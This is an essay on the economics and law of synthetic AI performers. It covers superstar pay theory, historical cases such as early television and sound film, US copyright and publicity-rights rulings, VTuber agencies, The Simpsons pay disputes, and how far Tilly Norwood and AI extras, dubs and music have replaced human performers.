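### When people want to follow the same star

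Adler proposed the other explanation in 1985. He believes many artists are good enough to be stars. People enjoy a performer more as they learn about her by watching her, reading about her and talking about her with friends. Popular performers are easier to read and talk about, so people prefer someone whom others already follow.

Luck can decide which of several equally good performers becomes a star. If a few more people happen to pick one of them, others join them and her lead grows. Performers also try to create such a lead themselves, for instance by buying copies of their own books to get onto a bestseller list. Adler repeats an account of how Albert Einstein became the popular symbol of genius. Thousands of New York Jews went to the port in 1921 to greet a Zionist delegation that included him, and newspapers reported that the crowd had come for Einstein and relativity.

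In the example, suppose the two singers are equally good and each worth $9 to a listener, but the famous one is worth another $1 because everybody's friends know her songs. She again earns nearly $1 million, but this time an equally good unknown singer can't take her audience even by giving recordings away.

| What happens | If the star's $1 lead comes from talent | If it comes from shared attention |
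|---|---|---|
| An unknown synthetic singer performs as well as she does | Her rent disappears | She keeps her $1 million |
| The synthetic singer also becomes the one everybody follows | Her rent disappears, and the owner gains none | The owner gets the $1 million |

If attention matters most, a firm needs to make its persona famous as well as convincing. Borghans and Groot objected to Adler's theory, arguing that would-be stars would spend the prize on publicity. Adler replied that when many people have an equal chance, each will spend little. If twenty singers with equal chances competed for $1 million, none would spend more than $50,000, so the winner would keep at least $950,000, but together they might spend the whole million. A firm that owned twenty synthetic singers could avoid most of that spending by promoting only one, although it would still have to compete with other firms.

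Fame may also take a long time to build. Stat Significant's *Is Movie Stardom in Decline?* describes a late-2023 survey that asked consumers which actor they most wanted to see in cinemas. Nobody in the top 15 was under 44. A synthetic performer doesn't have to age, so its owner could at least profit from its fame for longer.

### What television did to entertainers' pay

Television gave a few performers much bigger audiences, and it reached different cities at different times. Early stations had to film live near their antennas, so a new station gave local entertainers a chance to reach far more people. In *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, Koenig (2021) used census data from 1940 to 1970 to compare 722 local labour markets for actors, athletes, dancers, musicians and other entertainers. In an earlier draft, he estimated that a station nearly tripled the audiences of top entertainers.

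A local television station roughly doubled the share of entertainers whose pay put them in the top 1 percent of American earners, from 4 percent to 8 percent. The number between the 95th and 99th percentiles rose by about half, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. There were fewer entertainers at every level from the 25th to the 90th percentile, and more at the bottom. Total employment of entertainers fell by about 13 percent in areas that could receive a television signal.

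These results are unusually convincing because some places narrowly missed getting a station by accident. In 1948 the federal regulator found an error in its model of signal interference and stopped issuing licences for four years. Top entertainers' pay did not rise similarly in the places that missed out, and neither did the pay of doctors, engineers and managers in the places that got a station. After the videotape recorder arrived in 1956, stations no longer needed to film locally, and by 1970 the local effect on pay had disappeared.

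Korla Pandit, an organist who pretended to be Indian, was one of the performers who rose and fell with local television. He had a popular show in Los Angeles but tried and failed to become famous nationally. By the 1960s he was reportedly giving piano lessons and playing at events such as mall openings.

Koenig's findings match Rosen's predictions closely. But a television show also gives people across a city something to talk about, so Adler's theory could explain much of the same pattern. Koenig traced stars of 1950 back to the 1940 census and found that about 60 percent had already been in the top tenth of earners. Stations evidently hired people who were already successful, but we can't tell from this whether they owed their success to talent or fame.

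Film research suggests that popularity and artistic merit both matter. Allègre Hadida, who co-wrote a review of the evidence, told Cambridge Judge Business School that the effect of a star's popularity on ticket sales fades quickly after the opening weekend, unlike the effect of artistic merit. A synthetic performer might therefore struggle to fill cinemas on the first night without fame, or to keep them full without a convincing performance.

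### What sound did to silent actors

Early television mostly used the same kinds of acts that had succeeded on stage. Sound film was a harsher change, because it required actors to speak. Hanssen (2020) studied its effect on their careers in *What's Wrong with the Way I Talk?*, using records of nearly 10,000 actors who appeared in films between 1920 and 1940.

Film careers ended at a higher rate during the transition to sound in the late 1920s, among minor actors as well as stars. The rate had been 30 to 50 percent lower in the silent era, and it fell by only 10 percent once sound was established. Film careers therefore remained riskier than in the silent era, at least until 1940. Some of that may have been due to the Depression, which hit the studios just as they finished converting to sound.

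Yet Hanssen also found that the total number of actors cast in feature films rose substantially, partly because audiences liked sound. A new technology can end many careers and still create more parts than it destroys. But sound films needed living actors, while a studio with synthetic performers could fill some of the new parts with software.

### How much stars add, and who gets it

Anita Elberse's estimate that a star brings in about $3 million comes from a trading game. Harvard Magazine's *Taking Stock of Celebrity* (2008) explains that players of the Hollywood Stock Exchange buy and sell shares in films before their release. A price of 45 is a forecast that the film will take $45 million in its first four weeks. If the price rises when an actor joins the cast, the increase is an estimate of what the actor adds, even though the studio won't make a second version without that actor for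 comparison.

Elberse examined 1,258 casting announcements covering 602 actors and 496 films. In the week of the announcement, a film's forecast rose on average by $2.9 million when an actor joined or was in talks to join, and fell by $3.2 million when an actor dropped out or talks stalled. These averages include many lesser-known actors. Tom Hanks's casting in *The Da Vinci Code* raised its forecast by $43 million, close to what the star adds in the running example.

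Some castings lowered the forecast, as when Jessica Biel joined the remake of *The Texas Chainsaw Massacre*. Elberse suggests that players may have expected a bigger name. The method measures only surprises, so it can miss the value of a star everyone expected to get the part.

To find out who gets the extra money, Elberse looked at how the real share prices of the studios or their parent companies responded to the 100 announcements that had moved the game's prices most. She found no detectable change. We would expect this if stars are paid as much as they add, but investors in a company as large as Disney might also ignore a few million dollars.

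*Information, Blockbusters, and Stars* (Ravid, 1999) reached a similar conclusion from films made in the 1990s. Films with stars had higher revenue on average, but so did other films with big budgets. The working paper, *Information, Blockbusters and Stars?*, adds that neither stars nor big budgets were associated with higher returns on investment and that, if anything, cheap films did better.

Ravid also considered whether studios hire expensive stars as a signal. An executive who knows that a script is good might pay for a star to convince outsiders that it is. A cheap synthetic performer would be useless as a signal, because a studio with a bad script could afford one too. But Ravid's results on returns fit better with stars capturing the value they add.

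De Vany and Walls, in *Uncertainty in the movie industry*, doubt that anyone can measure a star's contribution to a film's success. They argue that word of mouth can take so many paths that nobody can trace the success to particular causes, and conclude that "the real star is the movie". If they are right, casting a synthetic star wouldn't reliably produce a hit either, though the studio would lose less on a flop.

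### Three ways the money could go

Adding more actors to the running example shows what might happen to those below the top. Suppose studios make twelve films a year, each earning 60 with an unknown lead. One star would add 40 to a film's earnings, and each of four middle-ranking actors would add 15. Each of the five can make two films a year, and could earn 10 elsewhere in the time each film takes. Together they can fill only ten of the twelve leads, so the studios bid their pay up to the full amount they add. The star earns 80 a year and the others earn 30 each.

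Now a digital performer enters the market. It adds 30 to any film and can appear in as many as studios like. A middle-ranking actor won't work for less than 10, and at that price she leaves a studio only 5 better off than an unknown would. The digital performer's owner can therefore charge just under 25 a film and win every lead role the star doesn't take. The star can charge just under 35 to appear in person. If every studio instead had its own equally good digital performer, nobody could charge for one.

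| Digital performer | Star | Four middle-ranking actors together | Firm that owns it | Studios' gain over using unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 120 | | 0 |
| One synthetic star, owned by a firm | 70 | 80 | 250 | 60 |
| The human star's own replica | 320 | 80 | | 60 |
| Many equally good personas, free to studios | 20 | 80 | | 360 |

The middle-ranking actors earn 80 in every case, all of it from work outside film. Their earnings don't depend on whether the star or a firm owns the digital performer, though the star's depend on it heavily.

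The digital performer would need to appear in only three films a year to remove the middle-ranking actors' rent, so this could happen even if audiences tired of seeing the same face in ten. With the star in two more films, seven leads would remain for four actors. Those actors could make eight films between them, so they would undercut one another until their pay fell to 10. They would do better if cheaper production led studios to make many more films, as long as those films used human leads.

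The closest existing market to one for synthetic performers is probably that of VTubers, livestreamers who appear as animated characters. They are not synthetic, since living people perform most of the characters, but viewers see a persona that an agency may have helped to create. *Who Reaps All the Superchats?* (2025) reports that VTubers received an average of $2,667 a month in payments that viewers attach to their messages. The median was $127, and a quarter of VTubers received nothing. Those with the highest incomes were more likely to belong to large agencies. Most of the money went to a few performers even though an animated character is cheap to make. Firms that own synthetic performers might see the same pattern, with a few valuable personas and many failures.

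**Stars use replicas.** This outcome is the most like early television, which let top entertainers reach more people. Films already reach the whole world, but a replica would let a star appear in more of them. In the example, it quadruples her income, even though each film with the replica gains less than one with her in person. Under Adler's theory, earnings would become even more concentrated, because more films would give audiences more to know and discuss about her. But if firms also owned synthetic performers as good and as famous as she is, competition would take away most of the 320.

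If attention were spread over many personas, the star and the middle-ranking actors in the example would each earn 20. Statistics on actors' pay would show perfect equality, because the rent would have gone to the studios, or to audiences if studios competed on price.

Even if cheap synthetic personas spread attention across more performers, the effect may not last. People who want to share a favourite with their friends have a reason to converge on a few again, and recommendation software may also concentrate attention. *"Rich-Get-Richer"?* (2025) studied creators who earn money from fans through the membership site Patreon. Creators whose audiences came from YouTube or Instagram, where recommendations are stronger, had more unequal earnings and a weaker middle class than creators whose audiences came from Twitter. The study doesn't prove that recommendations caused the difference. It predicts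 that AI will make it easier to become a creator but won't reduce inequality unless the platforms change how they direct attention.

### Performers in the middle

Middle-ranking film actors had little security even before generative AI. In *Star Power and Risk*, McMahon (2023) counted roles in Hollywood films, using the first 20 names in each cast list. In the 1930s, an actor with more roles than 90 percent of the others had 24. In the 2010s, an actor at that rank had two, and the median actor had one. Many of these actors also worked in television, which the count omits. Meanwhile, the same actors have increasingly appeared in the most widely released films.

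Supporting actors may have some protection from synthetic replacements, but only if they have made successful films themselves. Elberse found that a star with a record of hits adds more to a film when the other actors have good records too, so a studio that surrounded its star with unknown synthetic performers might lose part of what it was paying her for. At average levels, though, this effect was worth only about $600,000 a film.

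When audiences move to a star, the performers who lose their parts lose both income and the satisfaction of performing. Adler points out that the star gains the lost income, but nobody gains the lost satisfaction. He thinks this loss is easiest to justify when the star is more talented. If she is merely more famous, the benefit to audiences of all following the same person has to outweigh the lost satisfaction.

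Actors who no longer get parts could still earn money if AI companies paid for the recordings they train their software on. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) models such payments. Displaced creators who share in the sales of AI-made work can gain as the AI improves, even though it takes more of their own sales. If all creators get equal shares, those who contribute little to the software still have a reason to supply their work. Paying by contribution shifts money to the best creators, and when some creators' work is much more useful to the software than others', the rest may get too little to make taking part worthwhile.

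## What can a company own in a performer it invents?

In the last example, a firm that owned the only synthetic star earned 250 a year by charging studios to use it. If every studio had an equally good one, the firm would earn nothing. The value of an invented performer therefore depends on whether its owner can stop other companies from using it. American law has no single right that covers a whole performer, and it protects some parts much better than others.

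| Part | What protects it in the US | How well |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Trademark | Well, while the owner uses it in business and a rival's use would confuse customers |
| Look, if a person drew it | Copyright | Well against copying, but not against a similar face that somebody else designs independently |
| Look, if software generated it from a written prompt | Perhaps trademark | Poorly |
| Voice | Contracts with anyone whose voice went into it, and perhaps trademark | Poorly |
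| Films and recordings | Copyright in what people contributed | Well against copying a whole film, less well against lifting a generated face out of it |
| Underlying AI model | Secrecy and contracts | Well until it leaks, but not against a rival that builds its own |
| The public's attachment | Nothing directly | Only as well as the name and look |

In *Tilly Norwood*, a law review post about the best-known synthetic performer, Sobhanian suggests that a studio might hold the copyright in such a performer's footage while a programmer holds rights in the code. The studio's claim is more doubtful because it depends on how much of the footage a person made.

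### Copyright needs a human author

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested this rule in 2019, when he applied to register the copyright in a picture and named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its only author. The U.S. Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the refusal in March 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The court relied on the Copyright Act as a whole, because several of the Act's rules make little sense if the author is a machine. For example, copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, an author's widow or children can inherit certain rights, and a transfer of ownership needs a signature.

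Thaler also argued that the machine was his employee. This matters to studios, which rely on the rule that an employer counts as the author of what its employees create. Copyright in such work lasts for 95 years from publication or 120 years from creation, whichever ends first. But the court held that a human must have created the work, so a studio can't get a copyright by "employing" software.

The decision leaves room for copyright in work that people make with AI. Thaler had told the Copyright Office that the machine worked on its own, and the court declined to consider his later argument that he was the author because he had built and used it. The court noted that a person who uses AI as a tool can be an author, but it did not have to decide how much that person must do to qualify.

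The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025) concludes that, with current technology, written prompts alone don't make the user the author of the output. As an illustration, the Office prompted Google's Gemini for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The software filled in the cat's breed, pose and expression, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. The same prompt produced a very different cat the second time. In the Office's view, the prompt supplied only an idea, which copyright doesn't protect, and the software determined how that idea was expressed. Revising the prompt hundreds of times doesn't help, because copyright depends on authorship rather than effort.

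Some scholars disagree. Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag told the U.S. Copyright Office that people should count as authors if their instructions are detailed enough for the result to reflect their own conception. The Office accepts that better tools might one day give users enough control to qualify as authors, but it sees no need to change the law now.

A federal court in Colorado may settle part of this dispute. Jason Allen used the image generator Midjourney to make a picture that won a state fair's digital art competition in 2022, and he sued the U.S. Copyright Office for refusing to register it. The Office's *US Reply Brief and Cross Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that the image from Midjourney is not copyrightable and that Allen revised it only modestly afterwards. The case was pending in July 2026, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces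 Another Copyright Test* (2026).

A studio can strengthen its claim by having a person draw the performer first. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a masked face surrounded by roses and used an AI system to turn the drawing into a photorealistic image. The Copyright Office registered the image, but only for the parts of the drawing that were still visible, such as the outline of the mask and the position of the nose and mouth. Kashtanova made no claim to the realistic nose and lips or to the lighting. A studio that made a synthetic actor this way would therefore have no copyright in the realism that makes the sketch pass for a person.

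The Office also says that tools for selecting and changing parts of an image may give a user enough control for copyright, depending on the case. A film with AI-generated effects is copyrightable as a whole even if the effects alone are not. A rival couldn't copy a studio's film and sell it, but it might be able to put the same generated face in its own film.

### What could a rival copy?

Copyright can protect a character separately from any one film. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that courts have protected James Bond, Rocky, Godzilla and E.T. But in 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, refused to protect "Eleanor", the Ford Mustang in *Gone in 60 Seconds*. The firm adds that courts might give characters less protection when they appear in AI-generated works.

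Copyright protects the characters a synthetic performer plays better than it protects the performer's face and voice. Several actors have played James Bond, who is recognizable by the name, job and habits his writers gave him. Writers could do the same for any character a synthetic performer plays. But a performer who makes many films plays a different character in each, and the face and voice are what connect them. The TMCA's *Who Owns an AI Celebrity* explains that copyright covers a particular photograph, video or recording, but not a face, voice or performing style in the abstract.

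Trademark law does not require a human author. According to Debevoise & Plimpton's *Practical Considerations for Managing IP Risk in AI-Generated Content* (2026), protection depends on whether a logo, slogan, character or other element shows customers who is behind a product. A performer's name can easily do this.

A voice is harder to protect. Jonathan Love, writing for the law firm Parsons Behle, says no court has yet ruled on whether a synthetic voice can infringe a trademark. A New York court came close to doing so in July 2025, in a case against Lovo, a company accused of selling AI clones of people's voices without permission. *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP* (Tushnet, 2025) reports that the court rejected the trademark claims and most of the copyright claims. The owner of an invented voice might do no better with similar claims.

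The AI model behind a performer is easier to guard. A company can keep the model and its reference images secret, and sign contracts with employees and suppliers that bar them from using either elsewhere. But a contract binds only those who sign it, and secrecy can't stop a rival from building a lookalike from what appears on screen.

Copying wouldn't help a human star, because a second studio that can copy the first one's synthetic performer needs her less. In the running example, her pay falls from 30 to 20.

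The company that made the persona popular has more reason to worry about copying. In the earlier example, a trial that cost 5 had an expected gain of 20, from a one in twenty chance of finding a persona that would add 40 to each of ten films. If rivals could copy a successful persona after its first film, and competition then removed the owner's whole advantage, the expected gain would fall to 40 ÷ 20 = 2, which doesn't cover the cost of the trial. The owner would have to prevent copying for at least three films to make the trial worthwhile. Studios have the same difficulty with human newcomers, except that the gain they lose goes to the actor rather than to rivals or audiences.

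Owning the name might be enough to solve this problem. If audiences want to follow the performer their friends follow, as Adler argues, a copy with the same face and a different name would be worth less to them. Suppose the name alone preserves 15 of the 40 on each of the nine later films. The expected gain is then:

(40 + 9 × 15) ÷ 20 = 8.75

This is more than the trial costs, so a company that can't fully own a face may still find it worthwhile to make one famous, if audiences care about the name.

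### When a persona resembles a real performer

A company that invents a performer can also violate a real person's *right of publicity*, which comes mainly from state law and lets people control the commercial use of their identity. Two California cases about advertisements show that this right can extend well beyond copies of someone's actual face or voice.

In 1985 the advertising agency Young & Rubicam was making Ford commercials with hits of the 1970s and wanted the original singers. Bette Midler's manager declined. The agency had a licence to use the song it wanted her to sing, so it hired Ula Hedwig, who had been one of Midler's backup singers for ten years, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. Many of Hedwig's friends thought they were hearing Midler.

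Copyright did not protect Midler because nobody can copyright a voice, and federal law lets performers imitate each other's recordings as closely as they can. California's publicity statute did not help either, because it covered only a person's actual voice, and the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's. But in *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), the Ninth Circuit held that sellers break California's judge-made law if they deliberately imitate a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. The judges reasoned that what the advertisers took was worth whatever the market would have paid Midler to sing. The ruling stopped an employer from improving its fallback by imitating the singer who had turned it down.

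The singer Tom Waits won a similar case in 1992 over a snack-food commercial, according to WIPO's *In the Courts* (2007). He believed musicians should never do commercials, so the advertiser could not have hired him.

The Ninth Circuit went further in the same year, in *White v. Samsung Electronics America Inc* (1992). Samsung had advertised its video recorders with a robot in a wig, gown and jewellery, standing beside the letter board from the game show *Wheel of Fortune*. Vanna White, the show's hostess, sued. The appeals court agreed with the trial court that a robot with mechanical features was not her likeness. But it held that Samsung might still have used her identity, since only one person dressed like that and turned letters on that set.

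The advertisers' intentions mattered in both cases. Young & Rubicam had played Midler's record to Hedwig as a model, and the advertisers called the robot picture the "Vanna White" ad. A prompt that asked for someone like a named actor would probably be similarly damaging evidence. The *Midler* rule would not cover an accidental resemblance, or a voice that few people know. A face blended from thousands of others may not bring any of them to mind, and then none of those people would have this kind of claim.

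Films may also have more freedom than advertisements. The *Midler* opinion quotes the view that "informative or cultural" uses of a person's identity are immune, while uses that merely exploit the person are not. A synthetic actor who slightly resembles a star might therefore be lawful in a drama but not in a car commercial.

Cloning a real person's voice is riskier. In the Lovo case, the New York court let claims under the state's publicity law proceed. Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025) explains that the court regarded a voice clone as a recognisable representation of someone's identity. A studio can own a performer that does the same job as its star, but it takes a serious legal risk if audiences recognise the star in it.

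### Owning the character without owning the actor

Companies have long owned characters that living people perform. George Wendt and John Ratzenberger played Norm and Cliff, two regulars at the bar in the television comedy *Cheers*. Paramount, which owned the show, licensed a company called Host to open *Cheers* bars in airports. Host furnished the bars with two talking robots, one fat and the other dressed as a postman. It named the robots Hank and Bob in a half-hearted attempt to avoid a lawsuit.

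The actors sued in 1993. Paramount replied that it alone had the right to market the show it had created, according to ABC News' *Norm and Cliff Fight Cheers Robots*. The trial judge found that the robots resembled the actors only in that one was heavier than the other. The Ninth Circuit overturned that decision in 1997. According to LexPlug's *Wendt v. Host International, Inc*, the court held that robots that evoke an actor can violate the actor's rights, and that a jury should decide whether these did.

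In 1999 the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear *Wendt v. Host International, Inc*, and Judge Kozinski set out the studio's side in a dissent. Viewers can't see Norm without thinking of Wendt, he argued, so the ruling let actors block a studio's use of its own characters. He imagined a *Seinfeld* spin-off that needed a new actor to play Newman, a fat postman. The original actor could sue if the new one reminded viewers of him. Kozinski noted that a jury had awarded Vanna White $400,000 over a robot that looked nothing like her. If Wendt and Ratzenberger wanted control over the characters after they left, he wrote, they should have negotiated for it beforehand.

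In 1986 another federal appeals court took a view closer to Kozinski's, holding that baseball players could not use their publicity rights to veto game broadcasts whose copyright their clubs owned. The law on who controls a character that viewers identify with an actor is therefore unsettled. A studio with a synthetic performer would avoid the dispute, because viewers would not identify the character with an actor.

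*The Simpsons* is a better test of how much an unseen performer is worth. Fox owned the characters, and six actors supplied most of the main voices. Press reports put the pay of each at roughly these amounts:

| Period | Pay per episode |
|---|---|
| Until 1998 | $30,000 |
| 1998–2004 | $125,000 |
| 2004–2008 | $250,000 to $360,000 |
| 2008–2011 | $400,000 |
| From 2011 | Just over $300,000 |

In the 1998 dispute, Fox threatened to replace the cast and began preparing to audition new voices, but it ended up paying the actors four times as much as before. In 2004 the actors stopped coming to script readings and demanded $360,000 an episode, and about a month later they got a large raise. By 2008 their pay was thirteen times what it had been ten years earlier. Fox would have had little reason to pay so much if it had expected audiences to accept soundalikes.

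In 2011 Fox got the actors on The Simpsons to take a pay cut by threatening to end the show unless it became cheaper to make. An owner that would rather stop production than pay the old rate has less to gain from a deal, so there is less to share. Harry Shearer, the voice of Mr Burns and Ned Flanders, said he would accept a cut of more than 70 percent in return for a small share of the profits. By his account, Fox would not consider it. The company was willing to pay a very high wage, but it wanted to keep the residual claim, which is the right to the profits left after costs.

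The actors had much more bargaining power together than separately. When Shearer left on his own in 2015, the producers said they would recast his characters, and he returned within about two months. From 2020 the show replaced the white actors who voiced several non-white characters, including Carl and Dr Hibbert, and carried on without difficulty. Recasting Homer, Marge, Bart and Lisa all at once would have been a much bigger risk.

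### Virtual streamers and their agencies

Virtual streamers, or VTubers, talk to their audiences for hours, often without a script, so viewers get to know the performer behind the character. Kizuna AI, who popularized the format after her 2016 debut, claimed to be an artificial intelligence, but a voice actress performed her.

In 2019 the Japanese company Activ8, which owned Kizuna AI, introduced several versions of the character with different voices. A character with several performers can appear in more places and can continue if one of them leaves. But many fans objected, fearing that the company meant to replace the original performer. In 2020 Activ8 revealed that the original performer was Nozomi Kasuga and gave her an advisory role in a new company that would manage Kizuna AI. Some of the additional versions became separate characters. The original Kizuna AI went on a long break in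 2022 and returned in 2025.

It is hard to tell how much money the company lost by adding voices, because Kizuna AI also had many more competitors by 2019. But even though the company owned the character's name and design, fans did not treat the performers as interchangeable.

The biggest Japanese agencies also seem to doubt that a new performer could keep a character's audience. Cover, which runs Hololive, and Anycolor, which runs Nijisanji, generally own their streamers' characters. A streamer who leaves has to give up the character, and the agency normally retires it instead of hiring someone else to play it, even though this means abandoning a famous name and design.

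YouTube takes 30 percent of the payments that viewers attach to their messages, and the agency and the streamer divide the rest under private contracts. Both agencies earn more from merchandise than from streaming. Merchandise depends on the character's name and image, which the agency owns, so the agency has a strong bargaining position over those sales, although streamers usually get a share.

Even when the agency owns the character, the split should depend on whether viewers would follow the character or the streamer who plays her. Suppose the streamer and the character earn 100 together. If viewers care mainly about the character, the agency might earn 60 with a new performer, and the streamer might earn 10 under a new name. Staying together then gains them 30. If they split that gain equally, the streamer gets 25, like the film star in the running example. If viewers care mainly about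 the streamer, the agency might earn only 30 without her, and she might earn 50 without the agency. The gain is then 20, so she gets 60 and the agency gets 40.

Viewers sometimes follow the performer to a new character. In February 2024 Anycolor ended its contract with the streamer who played Selen Tatsuki, one of its English-language characters. She resumed streaming as Dokibird, an independent character, and soon had hundreds of thousands of subscribers. The dispute drew a lot of attention, so a streamer who leaves quietly might not do as well.

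### A voice that anyone can use

Hatsune Miku separates the voice from the performer more completely. The Japanese company Crypton Future Media released her in 2007 as a library of sounds for Vocaloid, Yamaha's singing software, with a drawing of a teenage girl on the box. The voice actress Saki Fujita recorded the sounds. Anyone who buys the software can enter words and a melody and have Miku sing them without Fujita's involvement, so Fujita can't hold up new songs by refusing to sing. She can bargain before she makes the recordings, and again if Crypton wants new ones for a later version.

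Crypton also gave up a good deal of control. People can sell songs they make with the software, and fans can draw Miku and share the pictures for free, but companies need Crypton's permission to use her image commercially. The fans' songs and pictures made Miku famous at little cost to Crypton, which kept the name and the commercial licences. A company with weak copyright in its persona could do the same, since it may gain more from letting people spread the character than it loses from copying.

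Some of the rent that might have gone to a singer went to songwriters instead. Kenshi Yonezu first became known for Vocaloid songs that he released under the name Hachi. Listeners followed him rather than the person who had supplied the voice, and he later became one of Japan's most successful singers under his own name.

### Would a persona with no human inside be different?

The *Simpsons* actors and the virtual streamers kept a rent because audiences would have noticed and minded if they had been replaced. The owner of a fully synthetic performer could keep the same voice for decades, so it would not have to risk losing its audience by replacing the performer.

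But an owner that rents its AI model would still depend on the supplier. If the supplier withdrew or changed the model, the performer might look or sound different, and fans might object, as Kizuna AI's fans did. The supplier could therefore charge more to keep the old version running, much as an actor can charge more to keep playing a part. An owner with its own copy of the model would be less exposed to this risk.

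Audiences might also become attached to a person behind the scenes. If a synthetic streamer is popular for its jokes, the writer could leave and give a new character the same sense of humour. This is less likely in films, since many people work on each one and most viewers could not name the writer.

Copyright gives the owner another reason to keep people involved, because the material it can protect most strongly comes from human designers, writers and editors. These people could also bargain for more pay. But if audiences don't know who they are, the owner can replace them more easily than Fox could have replaced the actor who voices Homer Simpson.

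## How well do synthetic performers replace human ones today?

A synthetic performer normally affects actors' pay and parts only once it is worth more to the studio than the best human replacement. Studios don't publish either value, but finished productions, costs and audience experiments give some idea of which kinds of work had reached that point by late 2026. Leading film roles probably had not, judging by Tilly Norwood's career.

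### What has Tilly Norwood appeared in?

The AI actor Tilly Norwood was created by Xicoia, the AI division of Particle6, a British production company founded by the Dutch actress and producer Eline van der Velden. Her team made about 2,000 versions of the character before presenting it in 2025, according to CBS News' *AI actor Tilly Norwood set to star in first feature film*. Van der Velden wanted Norwood to be the next Scarlett Johansson, and Particle6 said that using the character could cut production costs by 90 percent.

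The character Norwood first appeared in July 2025 in "AI Commissioner", a comedy sketch scripted by ChatGPT. The Guardian's reviewer found it technically competent but "relentlessly unfunny to watch", and noticed that Norwood's teeth kept blurring into a single white block. In social media clips that autumn, Norwood only delivered monologues to the camera. Michigan Public (2025) noted that it was unclear whether the character could play a scene with another actor.

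Van der Velden's remark that talent agencies were interested in Norwood caused an uproar. Several actresses suggested boycotting any agency that signed her, and two big agencies, Gersh and WME, said they would not sign her. SAG-AFTRA accused Norwood's makers of "using stolen performances to put actors out of work", according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Refutes the Idea of ‘AI Actors’ Like Tilly Norwood*. Van der Velden replied that she hoped people would welcome AI "as part of the wider artistic family", Fortune (2025) reported.

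Norwood's March 2026 music video credited 18 people, including an actor, and the singing came from the music software Suno. In July, Particle6 announced a feature film, *Misaligned*, with Norwood in the lead. Nobody had cast Norwood in a film before then, according to CP24's *AI actress Tilly Norwood to star in feature film* (2026), so its first film role came from the company that made it. The company said it was too early to discuss a release date or whether the film would go to cinemas or streaming.

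Norwood's finished work consists of a sketch, some clips and a music video. No paying audience has seen the character, so a studio could hardly use it as a credible threat when negotiating with a star. The promised saving of 90 percent is also doubtful, because *Misaligned* will use human writers, technicians and actors, and van der Velden says that AI filmmaking needs "substantial amounts of human craft, skill, judgement and time". If one of those actors voices Norwood, the character may not count as a synthetic performer under SAG-AFTRA's definition.

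### Have studios cast any others?

In May 2026, TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reported that two studio sources said the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. The sources were explaining why the studios had refused to pay the union a levy on such performers, so they had a reason to play down the studios' plans. But three months later, The Economist's *Hollywood is entering its AI era* also found little evidence that AI was about to replace film stars.

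Studios were also using AI for many other tasks, from script development to editing, though many preferred not to discuss them. Netflix said in July that it had used AI in making about 300 titles that year. For the film *Young Washington*, the director Jon Erwin used AI to add a torrent of water to a trench, which spared his actors a dangerous stunt but did not replace them.

Image quality is no longer the main obstacle to replacing human performers. In February 2026, a strikingly realistic AI video of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting on a rooftop spread online. Van der Velden showed The Economist how to make a ten-second clip of police arresting Norwood. It took four minutes to generate, and she said filming it on location would have taken half a day. At that speed, the software could generate a single take of a whole two-hour film in 48 hours. But she added that a professional clip would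 need more takes, and somebody would still have to choose between them and keep the performance consistent from shot to shot.

Makers of Chinese micro-dramas, low-budget serials watched on phones, increasingly use AI instead of actors. These serials don't depend on famous actors, so each actor adds little that a replacement wouldn't, and a synthetic performer only slightly better than that replacement can take the part.

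Hostility to AI can also make a production harder to staff. Amazon MGM approved *Punky Duck*, an AI-supported animated series, in May 2026, and its director quit two days later after receiving death threats.

### Extras, voices and models

An extra in a crowd scene is much easier to replace than a lead, because viewers barely look at any one face. The investor Kevin O'Leary argued in October 2025, while promoting his acting debut in *Marty Supreme*, that AI extras could save millions of dollars. Netflix has released something close to this in its documentary series *The American Experiment*, which has 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage, including scenes of historical battles. Netflix's co-chief, Ted Sarandos, said the company had produced these scenes "twice as fast and at half the cost" of other options.

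Those other options may have included conventional computer effects, which have filled out crowds for decades, so some of the saving could have come from effects artists' pay instead of extras' pay. Where AI does compete with extras, many already earn the union minimum and can't accept less to keep the work. If hiring a crowd for a day costs $50,000 and generating one costs $25,000, those extras lose the day's work.

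Job figures don't yet show how often synthetic performers replace human ones. Los Angeles County has lost more than a quarter of its film and television jobs since 2022, according to *AI & the Film Industry* (Hannan, 2026). But the decline began before AI could make usable film footage, and the period includes the 2023 strikes.

Dubbing actors are easier to replace than screen actors in one respect, since audiences never see them and the original star stays in the film. But dubbing still requires acting. Amazon added AI-generated English dubs to several Japanese animated titles in late 2025, then removed them after viewers complained about the flat delivery. A distributor that wouldn't otherwise pay for a dub might accept that quality, and then no actor would lose work. The threat is greater for routine narration than for a voice the audience already knows, like Homer Simpson's.

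A synthetic model in a fashion or advertising photograph has to look convincing in only one image. The August 2025 issue of Vogue carried an advertisement for the clothing brand Guess with an AI-generated model. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) suggests that viewers would not notice the difference without a label. In an online test, 169 people found AI-generated faces hard to tell from real ones. The researchers then recorded the brain activity and eye movements of 30 people looking at both kinds. The brain responses to AI and real faces were equivalent, but they changed with the label on the picture.

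This small study of faces suggests that an unknown model's face is no longer scarce. A famous model is safer from replacement because the advertiser is also paying for the public's interest in her. The study did not test advertisements, and it does not show that labels reduce sales.

### Why does so much AI music have so few listeners?

Synthetic performers have gone furthest in recorded music, where anyone can generate a finished song and upload it. The streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). The share first passed half in July 2026 (Belfiore, 2026, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*).

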